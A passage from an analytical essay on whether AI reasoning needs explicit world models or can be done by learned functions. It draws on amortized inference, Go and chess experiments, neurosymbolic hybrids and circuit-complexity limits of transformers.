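If the rule changes so that whoever takes the last stone loses, the right move with 22 stones changes from two to one. The search program needs one altered line, while the fitted function keeps outputting "two" until someone repeats the searches and retrains it. Lake and colleagues raised the same problem when they imagined changing the goal in *Frostbite*. Amortization gives faster answers to questions that came up in training, or to questions similar enough to them, but sacrifices some flexibility.

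People also seem to reuse earlier inferences when they reason. Psychologists had often modelled reasoning about probabilities as a general procedure that starts afresh with each question. Gershman and Goodman (2014) argued in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* that this would be wasteful for a brain that faces many related questions, and proposed that people keep partial results and reuse them. In their experiment, participants judged whether a soldier was loyal or a defector. Participants answered a harder question faster when they had first answered a simple one that was a step towards it, and their first answer helped to predict their second.

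This is evidence that people combine stored pieces, not that they do everything in a single pass. In *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman applied the idea in software, with a system that learns from past inferences to make later ones faster. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested it on a much larger scale in chess, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had the chess engine Stockfish use search to rate about 15 billion moves, which would take a single copy of the engine about 24 years, then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the ratings directly. Training a network to reproduce a slower system's output is called distillation, and here it produced a good but imperfect copy.

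The network's skill came from Stockfish's planning, but that doesn't settle what the trained function can do. A grandmaster's intuition also comes largely from earlier planning. The objection that the network merely stores the results of planning is stronger for problems that nobody can yet solve, even slowly, because no one has a stock of answers to fit a function to.

Pearl's roadworks are also a problem for amortization, because there are far too many possible combinations of closed streets to work out beforehand. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, gave a partial answer in a comment under Sutskever's essay. Photographs of people vary in hair colour, age, whether the person wears glasses, and so on. Ten such features with two values each make 1,024 combinations. A deep network can learn to detect each feature separately, so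 it needs enough examples of glasses and enough of red hair, but not of every combination. This works because glasses look much the same whatever the hair colour. Closed streets are harder, because whether one closure matters depends on which other streets are open, and a network has to learn that too.

### Ten layers, many times over

A player who thinks about a move for half an hour has time for about 180,000 neuron firings in a row. By Sutskever's own arithmetic, a network would need about 180,000 layers to do as much in one pass, and nobody knows how to train a network that deep. The basic attraction of the weak version is that a ten-layer network can take just as many steps if it runs 18,000 times and keeps its intermediate results.

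Sutskever was already leaning toward this view in 2015, when he told Beyer that depth makes networks powerful because it lets them do more steps in sequence, and that models with still more steps could express "more intricate algorithms". His example was attention, which at the time meant running a network for longer while it selected which part of the input to process next.

Levesque's addition pamphlet, with its 600 small look-ups, shows how repeating a small step can solve a larger problem. A function can add a whole list of numbers by doing one look-up at a time, writing down the running total and reading it back before the next look-up. It doesn't have to grow when the list gets longer, but it does have to learn where to look next. Language models do something like this when they write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called written reasoning or chain of thought.

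The weakness is that mistakes pile up, like the carrying slips in long addition. At 99.9 percent accuracy per look-up, all 600 come out right only about 55 percent of the time. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning and a former chief AI scientist at Meta, has used this calculation since 2023 to argue that language models are inherently unreliable, because if each word has some chance of making the answer wrong, a long answer will almost surely go wrong. The calculation assumes that errors are never corrected. That's true of a model that never checks its work, but a model that does can correct some of its errors, so the seriousness of the problem depends on how well it does that.

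Bengio set out a research programme for this kind of deliberate reasoning in a December 2019 lecture, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*. He used the same two terms from psychology as Geffner, but wanted the network to do the slow thinking as well as the fast. Attention would pick out a few variables at a time, much as a person can hold only a few things in mind, and the network would consist of modules that each learn one mechanism and can be recombined. Bengio and Anirudh Goyal later listed the assumptions to build into such a network. One is that a change in the world usually has few causes. When someone puts on sunglasses, every pixel of the scene changes, but a learner that represents "wearing sunglasses" as a variable needs to update only that variable.

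Lake and Marcus also call for variables, causes and reusable parts, but Bengio disagrees with them about how much of this structure a designer should supply. In his approach, the designer gives the network a general preference for such structure, and the network learns what the variables are during training.

Someone who thinks that reasoning needs explicit models may reply that the weak version concedes the point. On this view, a language model that writes "if I go here, she goes there", tries an alternative and compares the two is representing a situation and reasoning about it, which is the model-based approach carried out in prose. But the trouble with explicit models was always that people had to write them, along with the procedures for using them. If training supplies both, much of the models-needed view is gone, even if what the network writes down deserves to be called a model. A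 second objection is more damaging. Darwiche asked about functions that a computer can evaluate efficiently without reasoning, and 18,000 passes hardly fit that description. That seems right, so success with repeated use can't show that reasoning fits into the kind of function Darwiche described.

### Symbols as something one learns

The philosopher Jacob Browning and LeCun defend a related claim in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*. They write that both sides agree a human-like system must be able to manipulate symbols, as people do in algebra, but disagree about whether designers have to build that ability in. Marcus thinks they do, and proposes adding a hand-written symbolic module on top of a neural network. Browning and LeCun point to how children learn long multiplication, by following steps such as starting with the right-hand column and carrying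 to the left. They argue that humans invented symbols to coordinate with each other, and that mental calculation comes from practices we first learned outside our heads.

They also object that the module makes hybrids awkward to train as a whole. A symbolic rule either applies or doesn't, so it has no useful rate of change for gradient-based training to use. The hybrids that Geffner and Kambhampati describe avoid this problem by training the network separately.

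The essay appeared when the image generator DALL-E 2 was new, and Browning and LeCun acknowledge the failures of the time. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the system sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. Marcus thinks this shows that the system doesn't grasp how the parts of the sentence fit together and never will. Browning and LeCun think symbolic ability comes in degrees, so a system that gets such sentences half right may be partway to full symbolic ability.

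They also point to past criticisms that networks couldn't handle non-linear functions, then that nobody could train them, then that they needed too many labelled examples. Researchers solved each problem. This record is a reason to distrust confident predictions of failure, but it is a weaker reason to expect that networks will overcome the next obstacle unchanged, because researchers solved several of the earlier problems only by finding new ways to train networks. The essay itself says that scaling up won't be enough for human-like intelligence.

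Browning and LeCun favour the view that common sense mostly works without symbols: people simulate what might happen and predict which course of action will work out best. This requires a model of the world, though a learned one.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Defenders of learning often quote "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay from March 2019 by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton finds that several times in seventy years of AI research, researchers built their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helped for a while, until a general method that used growing computing power overtook it. His examples include speech recognition and computer vision, where learning displaced hand-designed features, and chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search.

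The chess example is a problem for anyone who cites the essay to support the strong version. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. AlphaZero, which uses both, fits the lesson better than a network that chooses each move in a single pass. Sutton opposes writing the content of models by hand, such as the fact that alarms detect smoke. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed even with that within days, noting that people had designed the shared connections that made vision networks work.

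Sutton also doesn't think that today's language models follow the lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they have no real goal, and that they learn to imitate what people say when they should be learning how their own actions affect the world. He has instead proposed a design that learns from experience, builds a model of what its actions lead to, and uses that model to plan.

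In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun similarly proposed a learned world model and a planner that tries out sequences of actions on it. In another example of amortization, a fast network then learns to reproduce the planner's choices, so familiar tasks no longer need the planner. Bengio also proposed a two-part system in 2025, called "Scientist AI", in which one part forms theories about the world and the other uses them to answer questions.

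All three still want systems to learn most of their abilities through training, but each now explicitly includes a model and something that reasons with it. Geffner, in turn, was training transformers and extracting planning rules from them in 2025, so the disagreement looks considerably smaller than it did in 2018.

Sutskever's criticism is about learning. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He compared such models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student does nearly as well after 100 hours, and will probably have the better career. In the terms used above, the first student has amortized a great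 deal over a narrow range of questions.

Sutskever still defended learned functions. When Patel doubted whether a network could learn to judge a half-finished line of reasoning, he replied that there was "nothing deep learning can't do", and he took people's ability to learn quickly as proof that a better method exists. He mentioned one possible obstacle, which he had also flagged in 2015, that human neurons may compute more than we think. Soon afterwards, The Decoder (2025) reported, he clarified that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements but something important would still be missing. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has published little about what that might be. In July 2026, according to the Russian-language news site The Insider, he said only that its research concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain works.

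## Which results would count for each side

By 2025, people on both sides wanted to combine learned functions with some kind of model, so either side can now claim almost any new result as support. To prevent that, people have to decide which results would count for each side before seeing them.

### Perception as whatever networks can do

Early AI researchers thought a program would have to comprehend a text before it could translate it. Then networks learned to translate passably by fitting functions to data, and Darwiche's colleagues counted language processing, like vision, as a kind of perception. They may have been right about translation. But if every task a network masters is then reclassified as perception, no result can count against the view that reasoning needs models. Defenders of learned functions can protect their view just as easily by answering every failure with the claim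 that the network was too small or needed more data.

One precaution is to name the task in advance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, for whom the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, was the one mathematical result that people had named beforehand as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. With earlier successes, one could still ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

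In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Two days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalize to much else. Marcus deserves some credit for predicting in 2024 that methods with checkable results would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. The Deep Blue comparison is less persuasive, because one could make it after a success in any single field.

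A more general precaution is to identify high-level tasks by criteria that don't depend on how a program does them, such as the number of interdependent steps, the novelty of their combination, and the time an expert needs.

Proofs show most clearly how steps can depend on one another. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies this statement". The relevant measure here is the longest chain in which every step needs the result of the one before, not the total number of steps. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but the chain is only three steps long if four people add the numbers in pairs, two add the four sums, and one adds the last two. A network can likewise do many operations in parallel, but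 its number of layers limits how many it can do in sequence.

The count still depends on which methods people know. The game with 21 stones seems to need a long search until someone notices that only the remainder after dividing the number of stones left by 4 matters. So the count should be based on the best method known before the test, and a network shouldn't lose credit for finding a shorter one.

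Novelty is harder to define, because every photograph is new if one compares pixels. A better question is whether familiar parts can require a different answer when combined in a new way. The mathematician Terence Tao described an extreme case in a March 2026 interview, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He said mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between unconnected areas.

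Object recognition shows all these marks only weakly. People name a dog in a fraction of a second, which leaves time for only a few steps in sequence, and a new photograph of a dog resembles earlier ones in the ways that matter for recognizing it.

Go scores high on these marks, at least when the players have time to think. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board through a series of forced moves, sometimes several dozen. A single stone on the far side can decide whether the chase works, so two nearly identical positions can require opposite moves. Professionals get eight hours each in some title matches, but at one second a move, players have to rely mostly on recognition, and the game looks much more like perception. The marks therefore apply only to Go at a particular standard of play.

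Producing a research proof would probably be the strongest evidence that neural networks can reason. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that a delicate 150-page proof requires hundreds of steps, and experts can need months of explanation before they trust a long one. Solving a homework exercise by following a worked example would be much weaker evidence.

A task should count as high-level only if it has all the marks. Finding one face in a photograph of a crowd, for example, can take minutes, though hardly any step depends on another. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a long chain of steps, but they follow a fixed procedure. A task that qualifies as high-level should keep the label even if a network masters it.

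### What counts as a function

People who agree on the task can still disagree about whether a function alone performed it. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, distinguish several kinds of chess program that play almost without search. Some take their move from a single forward pass. Others evaluate every legal move and pick the best. The same method in Go could take up to 361 passes, which is much less than AlphaGo's search but still involves a loop that compares options. If the network rates the position after each move, the program also has to apply the rules to produce that position.

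The strongest of these chess networks learned to predict how often a search program would try each move. Miłosz and colleagues point out two drawbacks of this training. The move the search tries most often isn't always the best one for a player who can't search, and a player without search reaches different positions from those in the training games. A poor result from such a network may therefore come from its training, so it doesn't show that no better function exists.

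| What produces the answer | Models-needed view | Functions-suffice view |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | A function; success on a high-level task counts against this view | A function; success supports the strong version |
| One pass per legal move | Nearly a function, with a one-move search around it | A function used several times; close to the strong version |
| A network trained on search but playing without it | A function, though its skill came from an explicit model | A function; its training doesn't matter once it plays alone |
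| A language model using written reasoning | Disputed; some see explicit reasoning in the written steps | A function applied to its own output; supports only the weak version |
| A model using code or a proof checker | A hybrid; success supports this view | A hybrid; credit depends on what the network contributed |

The last two rows are the most difficult. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) claims that the leading AI companies have proved him right, without admitting it, about combining neural networks with explicit symbols such as those of logic or computer code. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, ridiculed such combinations, and said in 2018 that recent progress had come from data and not from "people putting programs inside". OpenAI later let its models write and run Python code, which Marcus calls literally putting programs inside.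 His essay appeared just after the launch of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that did better on a hard exam with tools than without.

Marcus relies on the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of neurosymbolic AI, which includes AlphaGo and any language model with a code interpreter. He also thinks recent reasoning models borrow from symbolic AI when they work through several solutions and combine the results. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (Marcus, 2026) extends the claim to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Its leaked source code contains a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, which he likens to the if-then rules of classical AI.

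In the Hacker News thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one reader called the 2025 essay a surrender. The reader wrote that if giving a model Python is a win for Marcus, the big AI companies have been winning since 2022. Another replied that the whole point of the essay was that the leaders of the field had dismissed the need for such tools.

Hinton's dismissal of hybrids looks like a mistake, and Marcus was right to object to it. But, as with the earlier hybrids, a tool can help without being necessary. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* compares this use of code to a person using a calculator. People do arithmetic better with a calculator, but that doesn't mean they can't reason without one.

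The definition of a hybrid is also very broad. Scientific American calls it blurry and quotes Marcus on "a very large universe" of possible systems. These include AlphaGo and AlphaGeometry, whose network trains on problems that a symbolic program produced. If a long list of if-then statements is enough, most commercial software built around a language model qualifies. The definition still excludes a network that answers in one pass without tools, so if such a network succeeded on high-level tasks, that would refute the claim that hybrids are necessary.

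Marcus often argues against the idea that "scaling is all you need", as he and Belle do in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. Sutskever also rejects that idea but has not given up on deep learning. Evidence against pure scaling is therefore not, by itself, evidence for explicit models.

A defender of learned functions would add that the network decides when to use Python and then writes the program. Armin Ronacher (2026), a software developer, thinks newer Anthropic models were most likely trained with Claude Code, or something very similar, late in their training. But he also found that Claude Code's ordinary software retries badly formed requests from the model and repairs odd characters in them. Marcus accepts that the network writes the code, but expects errors when a problem is unlike those in its training.

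The simplest way to check whether a system needs a particular tool is to remove it. If the system then fails, and larger or better-trained networks also fail without it, the tool was probably necessary. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling considers the whole argument a distraction and uses whatever makes her robots better, which is sensible for someone building robots but doesn't answer Darwiche's question.

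Results that involve a proof checker need more care because the checker may contribute to the reasoning. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes modern AI models as fuzzy and statistical, while Lean's checker is an older, strictly literal kind of program. If a model writes a complete proof and Lean checks it once afterwards, Lean only verifies the result. If the model uses Lean's error messages to repair the proof, the two form a hybrid system. Even a checker that only accepts or rejects proofs can contribute a lot by picking out a correct one from many attempts. A model that gets a proof right 1 percent of the time has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 95 percent, of producing at least one correct proof in 300 independent attempts.

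When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) asked in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* whether the model had written each proof in one shot before Lean checked it or whether the process was iterative. He also asked for the failure rate. He says the announcement left out these facts, and without them nobody can place the system in the table.

Programs for the same task can also belong in different rows. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* contrasts the programs Google DeepMind used in two successive years for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2024 the company used specialized theorem-proving systems, and a year later it used Gemini Deep Think, which worked entirely in natural language. The 2024 systems were hybrids, whereas Deep Think could provide evidence for the weak version.

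### What each side should expect

Darwiche's 2018 article asked what functions could do with the data and computing power that researchers expected to have in, say, 10 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2038. For now, successes are more informative than failures. If a function masters a high-level task in 2026, that settles the question for that task, but a failure leaves it open until as late as 2038. If functions still fail at the task after that, their defenders could hope for better networks, but they would have lost the argument as Darwiche framed it.

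Darwiche also asked about a wide class of tasks, so success on one task isn't enough. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI models can solve the toughest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

In games, the relevant measure is the Elo gap between a network playing alone and the same network with search. If the strong version is right, the gap should shrink as networks grow, until search adds little. If reasoning needs explicit models, a substantial gap should remain even as larger networks improve both players.

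A shrinking gap could still favour the models-needed view if it shrinks too slowly. Suppose the gap is 600 points for a network with 100 million parameters, and each tenfold increase in size cuts it by a third. Getting below 50 points would take slightly more than six such increases, giving a network with over 100 trillion parameters, which is hardly practical. The gap can also shrink merely because two nearly perfect chess players draw most of their games, which brings their ratings closer even if one still sees much more than the other. The comparison should also fix the number of positions the search evaluates per move, because under a time limit a larger, slower network would evaluate fewer.

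For language models, the corresponding comparison is between answers with and without written steps. On the models-needed view, accuracy without written steps should fall quickly as the chain of dependent steps gets longer, and a much larger network should manage only a few more steps. Someone who holds the strong version expects the chain a network can manage without writing to keep getting longer, until it covers most of what people call reasoning. The weak version doesn't depend on the outcome, because it allows the model to write out its steps.

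Both sides expect networks to do worse on unfamiliar cases but disagree about how much worse. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) compares a language model to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and has no entry for 13 × 14. He grants that models generalize modestly, but expects them to do especially badly when a new problem differs from a familiar one in some subtle, important way. On the functions-suffice view, broad enough training should keep this drop in performance small.

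People also get worse when the rules change, so a drop in a network's performance is hard to interpret without a comparison. One could have a Go professional, a search program and a network play each other on a 17-by-17 board, and see whether the network does worse against the other two than it does on the standard 19-by-19 board. Companies keep most of the training data for language models secret, so the safest way to test a model on unfamiliar problems is to use ones written after its training ended.

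### A test with Go

Go is a good test of the strong version because Darwiche chose it as an example and because it has the marks of a high-level task when the players have time. The organizers would announce a limit on the network's size before anyone trains it. Ten billion parameters might be reasonable, since at two bytes each they would fit in 20 gigabytes on one good graphics card. The organizers should also limit the arithmetic per move, because otherwise a designer could stack thousands of layers that carry out a search within a single pass. The network would receive the position and the earlier moves, run once, and play the legal move with the highest probability. Its designers could train it however they liked, including by distillation from search.

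The network's human opponents would be top professionals with several hours each, since fast games mostly test recognition. Miłosz and colleagues note that nobody has tested the comparable chess networks at such slow time limits, and that one of them had ratings almost 600 points apart in two pools of players. The network would also play search programs that evaluate a fixed number of positions per move, such as 10, 100 or 1,000. The most informative opponent would be the same network with search added, because then only the search differs. The organizers could then report how many positions a search program must evaluate per move to play as well as the network does in a single pass.

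A handful of games wouldn't be enough. The only reported games between such chess networks and people, outside fast online play, are from a five-game exhibition. Even a player no better than the opponent would win 5–0 one time in 32.

Suppose that the network really wins 55 percent of its games, which makes it about 35 Elo points stronger than its opponent. The number of games needed to tell this from 50 percent is

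n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference between equal players to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting the difference if it is real. The square roots measure how much the result of a single game varies. The formula ignores draws, which are very rare in Go because the second player usually gets compensation that includes half a point. Detecting a bigger difference would take fewer games, about 30 if the network wins 75 percent of the time.

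It is easy to run 780 games against programs, but twenty professionals would have to play 39 games each, and at two hours per player per game that would take 1,560 hours of expert time. The games also have to differ. A network that always plays its most probable move will lose the same game again if its opponent repeats the winning moves, so the organizers should start from many opening positions and have the players swap colours.

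A network that scored 50 percent might still be weaker than its opponent, but by at most about 25 Elo points, because the margin of error over 780 games is about 3.5 percentage points.

If the network played about as well as both the professionals and a deep search, the models-needed view would be wrong about Go, and its defenders couldn't reclassify Go as perception afterwards. A clear loss to the professionals would count for the models-needed view, and more so the closer it came to 2038. A network that beat the professionals but lost to the search programs would be harder to interpret. It would approximate Go reasoning well by the standard of the best human players, but the search would still add something that the function had missed. The organizers should therefore choose their standard before the first game. Darwiche's own comparison was with hybrids, the harder standard.

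## How large a function for reasoning must be, and whether it can be learned

Part of Darwiche's question can be answered by proof, without a tournament. Computer scientists have proved that some functions can't be small, however they are trained, and that the usual training almost never finds certain very small ones. Most of these proofs concern perfect answers on inputs of unlimited length, so applying them to an ordinary Go board or a page of text takes some care.

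### What universal approximation leaves out

The usual support for the claim that networks can capture any behaviour is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989. Take any continuous function f, a limited range of inputs such as all numbers between 0 and 1, and a tolerance ε as small as you like. In a modern version of the theorem, there is then some number N, and some choice of the parameters a, w and b, for which

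g(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N max(0, w_N·x + b_N)

differs from f(x) by less than ε everywhere in that range. A single layer of N units is therefore enough. A similar theorem holds for transformers, as *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) notes.

The theorem puts no limit on N, gives no method for finding the parameters, and guarantees nothing outside the chosen range. A network can answer any yes-or-no question about n bits if it has a separate unit for every input whose answer is yes, but that is Levesque's table in another form. A cleverer layout doesn't help in general. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, each with two possible answers, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) different functions.

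A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so its parameter settings can produce at most 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) different functions. There are 2^(1.76 × 10¹³) yes-or-no functions of a 44-bit input, which is shorter than the word "reason" stored at 8 bits per letter, and the network can compute almost none of them.

Approximating a function picked at random is therefore infeasible. But the functions people care about are not random, and a network can be much smaller than the lookup table if a short computation gives the same answers. So the useful question is which computations fit into a network.

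### How much fits into one pass

Theorists measure computation with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free arrangement of gates, each of which takes bits from the input or from earlier gates and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so handling inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n.

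The class TC⁰ consists of the yes-or-no problems that such a family can solve with a depth that stays constant as n grows and a size that grows no faster than a power of n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Majority gates make it possible to count, and therefore to multiply, divide and sort, all of which are in TC⁰ (*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, 2025). Without majority gates the class is AC⁰, which is provably smaller.

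*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that anything a transformer with logarithmic precision can compute in a single forward pass lies in uniform TC⁰. Logarithmic precision means that doubling the input length adds only a fixed number of bits to each internal value, which is just enough to point to any position in the input. Real models are even more restricted, because they use the same 16 or 32 bits at every length. "Uniform" means that one simple program can generate the circuits for all input lengths. Without this requirement, the circuits for different lengths could be unrelated, and they could have answers built in that no program could compute.

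The idea of the proof is to convert a transformer into a circuit one layer at a time. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average over the other positions and then applies a small network to the result. A circuit with majority gates can average n short numbers at constant depth, so each layer becomes a circuit of constant depth. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, the whole circuit also has constant depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) later extended the result to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

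Tracking a ball under one of five cups through a list of n shuffles is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. It is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class of problems for circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of n. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) uses a similar example. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, a transformer can't follow longer and longer lists in one pass unless it gets more layers. *Let Me Think!* (2025) cites another common conjecture, that TC⁰ circuits can't determine whether roads connect two points on a map.

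Nearly everyone believes these conjectures, but nobody has proved them. As of August 2026, researchers did not even know whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*).

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit without relying on any unproven conjecture. The task is a chain of L look-ups, each of which needs the result of the one before. A transformer that reads from left to right, as most language models do, can't solve it with L layers unless its width grows as a power of the input length. A narrow transformer can solve it with L + 1 layers, or with one layer if it writes down the intermediate results.

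The result is important in theory, but it applies only to networks in which the number of attention heads, times their dimension, times the bits of precision, is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is the number of words in the input and L is the number of layers. For two layers and a million words, this maximum is 1,000,000^(1/256), or about 1.06. In any practical network the product is at least in the thousands, so the theorem shows that a limit exists but doesn't apply to any real model.

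In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how large a cup or road problem a transformer with a practical number of layers can solve. For the cups, the transformer merges the shuffles in pairs, so that the first and second become one combined shuffle, the third and fourth another, and so on. Each round halves the list, so 440,000 shuffles need only about 19 rounds. In their construction, a round takes four layers. A 32-layer transformer can handle 107 shuffles, and an 80-layer one, the depth of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, can handle 440,000. For road maps, doubling the number of points requires just two more layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion.

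These results show only that suitable weights exist in a slightly idealized transformer. In the accompanying experiments, though, the depth that networks needed to learn hard problems of the cups type closely matched the theory. This makes TC⁰ a much weaker argument against the strong version of the functions-suffice view, because a network that can't handle inputs of unlimited length can still handle every list of shuffles that anyone will ever type in.

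The cups are a favourable case because any two shuffles can be combined into one. Working out what follows from rules of the form "if A and B, then C" seems much harder. It is one of the hardest problems in P, and Merrill and Sabharwal list it among those that a single pass can't solve perfectly unless TC⁰ equals P. If a conclusion depends on a chain of a thousand rules, each needing the result of the one before, nobody knows a general way to reach it in 80 layers.

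### Written steps, loops and blank space

Written reasoning removes the limit on depth, because each pass can use the text produced by earlier passes. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that transformers with polynomially many written steps can solve exactly the problems in P.

One half of this is easy to prove. Each pass takes polynomial time, so polynomially many passes do too, and the system can't solve problems outside P. For the other half, the proof has the transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. For every step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the new symbol, the machine's internal state and the direction in which the head moved. To find out which symbol is under the head now,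 the transformer uses attention to add up all the moves so far, find the last time the head was in the same place, and read what it wrote then.

What a transformer can compute depends heavily on how many steps it writes. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input, the transformer stays inside TC⁰, as Kolaitis and Sengupta report. For the cups, it is enough if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) shows, perhaps most intuitively, that a transformer can imitate any circuit with T gates in T written steps, even at constant precision.

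Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem strongly supports the weak version of the functions-suffice view on the question of size. Whatever an efficient program can do, including a planner with a time limit, some fixed function can do by reading its own output. But a method that takes n² steps would need 100 million passes on a text of 10,000 tokens, and they themselves call polynomially many passes of a large model "likely intractable in practice". They also choose the weights by hand to imitate a machine, without any training, so a sceptic could fairly call the result a program stored in a network.

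One way to add computation without writing anything is padding, which appends blank tokens to the input to give the network more room to work in parallel. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that transformers with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰.

Adding two numbers is in TC⁰, so a padded transformer of fixed depth could in principle get every digit right at any length in a single pass. When a large language model makes a carrying error like those in *AI-rithmetic*, say in a fifty-digit sum, it is more likely that the model didn't learn the right function in training than that the function was too big.

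Another way is looping, or running the same block of layers several times. If the number of rounds grows like (log n)^d, padded transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC^d, whose circuits get deeper as d increases. Together, the classes for all values of d make up NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very fast. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found that such results barely depend on the type of attention or on the width. They depend mainly on the depth and on whether the precision grows with the input. If the precision is constant, the equivalent circuits lose their majority gates and TC becomes AC.

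According to *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025), looping is also stronger than writing out steps for the same small number of rounds, assuming a standard conjecture. This makes sense because each loop updates every position at once, while each written step adds only one token.

### Go on boards of every size

To study how the difficulty of Go grows with board size, theorists replace the 19-by-19 board with an n-by-n one. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that deciding who wins from a given position is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules. EXPTIME is the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. "Complete" means that Go is in this class and that one can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into a Go position.

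No transformer with logarithmic precision can determine the winner from every Go position on boards of every size using polynomially many written steps. If one could, deciding Go would be in P, and by Robson's translation, so would everything else in EXPTIME. But P is strictly smaller than EXPTIME, by a 1965 theorem that computers can solve more problems if they have exponentially more time. This proof does not rely on any unproven conjecture, and *Playing Games with Algorithms* (Demaine, 2012) describes results like Robson's as among the few true lower bounds in complexity theory.

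Strictly speaking, this is about determining the winner, which is what a perfect value network does. Choosing perfect moves is presumably as hard, since a position can offer a choice between two fights of which only one is winnable, and the right move then shows which one it is.

What is known about the difficulty of Go depends on the rule for repeated positions. The Japanese ko rule forbids only the immediate repetition of a position, so longer cycles can occur. Most American and Chinese rule sets forbid any repetition, and the exact difficulty of Go under those rules is unknown. Lichtenstein and Sipser, in *GO Is Polynomial-Space Hard*, had already shown that Go is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and their proof works under either kind of rule. Whether polynomial memory solves more problems than polynomial time is an open question,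 so written steps might conceivably be enough under the American rules. A single pass is not enough, because problems in uniform TC⁰ need only logarithmic memory, which provably solves fewer problems than polynomial memory.

Even parts of Go are PSPACE-hard. Wolfe proved this in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* for endgames that have split into separate small areas, and cited a similar result for ladders, which are long diagonal chases.

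A theorem about growth with board size can't rule out a compact function that plays well on the ordinary 19 by 19 board. Lichtenstein and Sipser point out that a large enough table could in principle hold a winning strategy for that board, though nobody could store such a table.

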